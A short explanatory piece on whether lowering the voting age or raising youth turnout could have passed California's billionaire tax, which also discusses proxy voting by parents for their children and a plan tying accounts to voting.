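Lowering the voting age to 16 would not have been enough to pass California's billionaire tax. The state has about a million 16- and 17-year-olds. If half of them had voted, and 76 percent had supported the tax, the same share as among likely voters under 30 in October, they would have closed about two fifths of the gap between yes and no votes. In 2020, Californians also rejected a narrower change, with 56 percent voting against letting 17-year-olds vote in primaries if they would turn 18 by the general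 election.

Higher turnout among young people who can already vote would add more votes than lowering the voting age to 16. If Americans aged 18 to 24 had voted at the same rate as those over 65 in 2024, they would have cast about 7.5 million more votes. Letting 16- and 17-year-olds vote would have added about 4 million if they had turned out at the same rate as 18- to 24-year-olds.

The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should vote on behalf of their children. Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan estimated that in Japan this would raise parents' share of the vote from about 24 to 37 percent and lower that of people over 55 from about 43 to 35 percent. No country has adopted the proposal for national elections. The extra votes would go to people in their thirties and forties, many of whom have their own retirement accounts to protect.

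Gardels's plan to give accounts only to people who vote would affect turnout without changing who is eligible to vote. Young people would have the most to gain, since they vote least now and are most likely to live long enough to collect the money. But the plan would first need approval from an electorate in which many young people don't vote.
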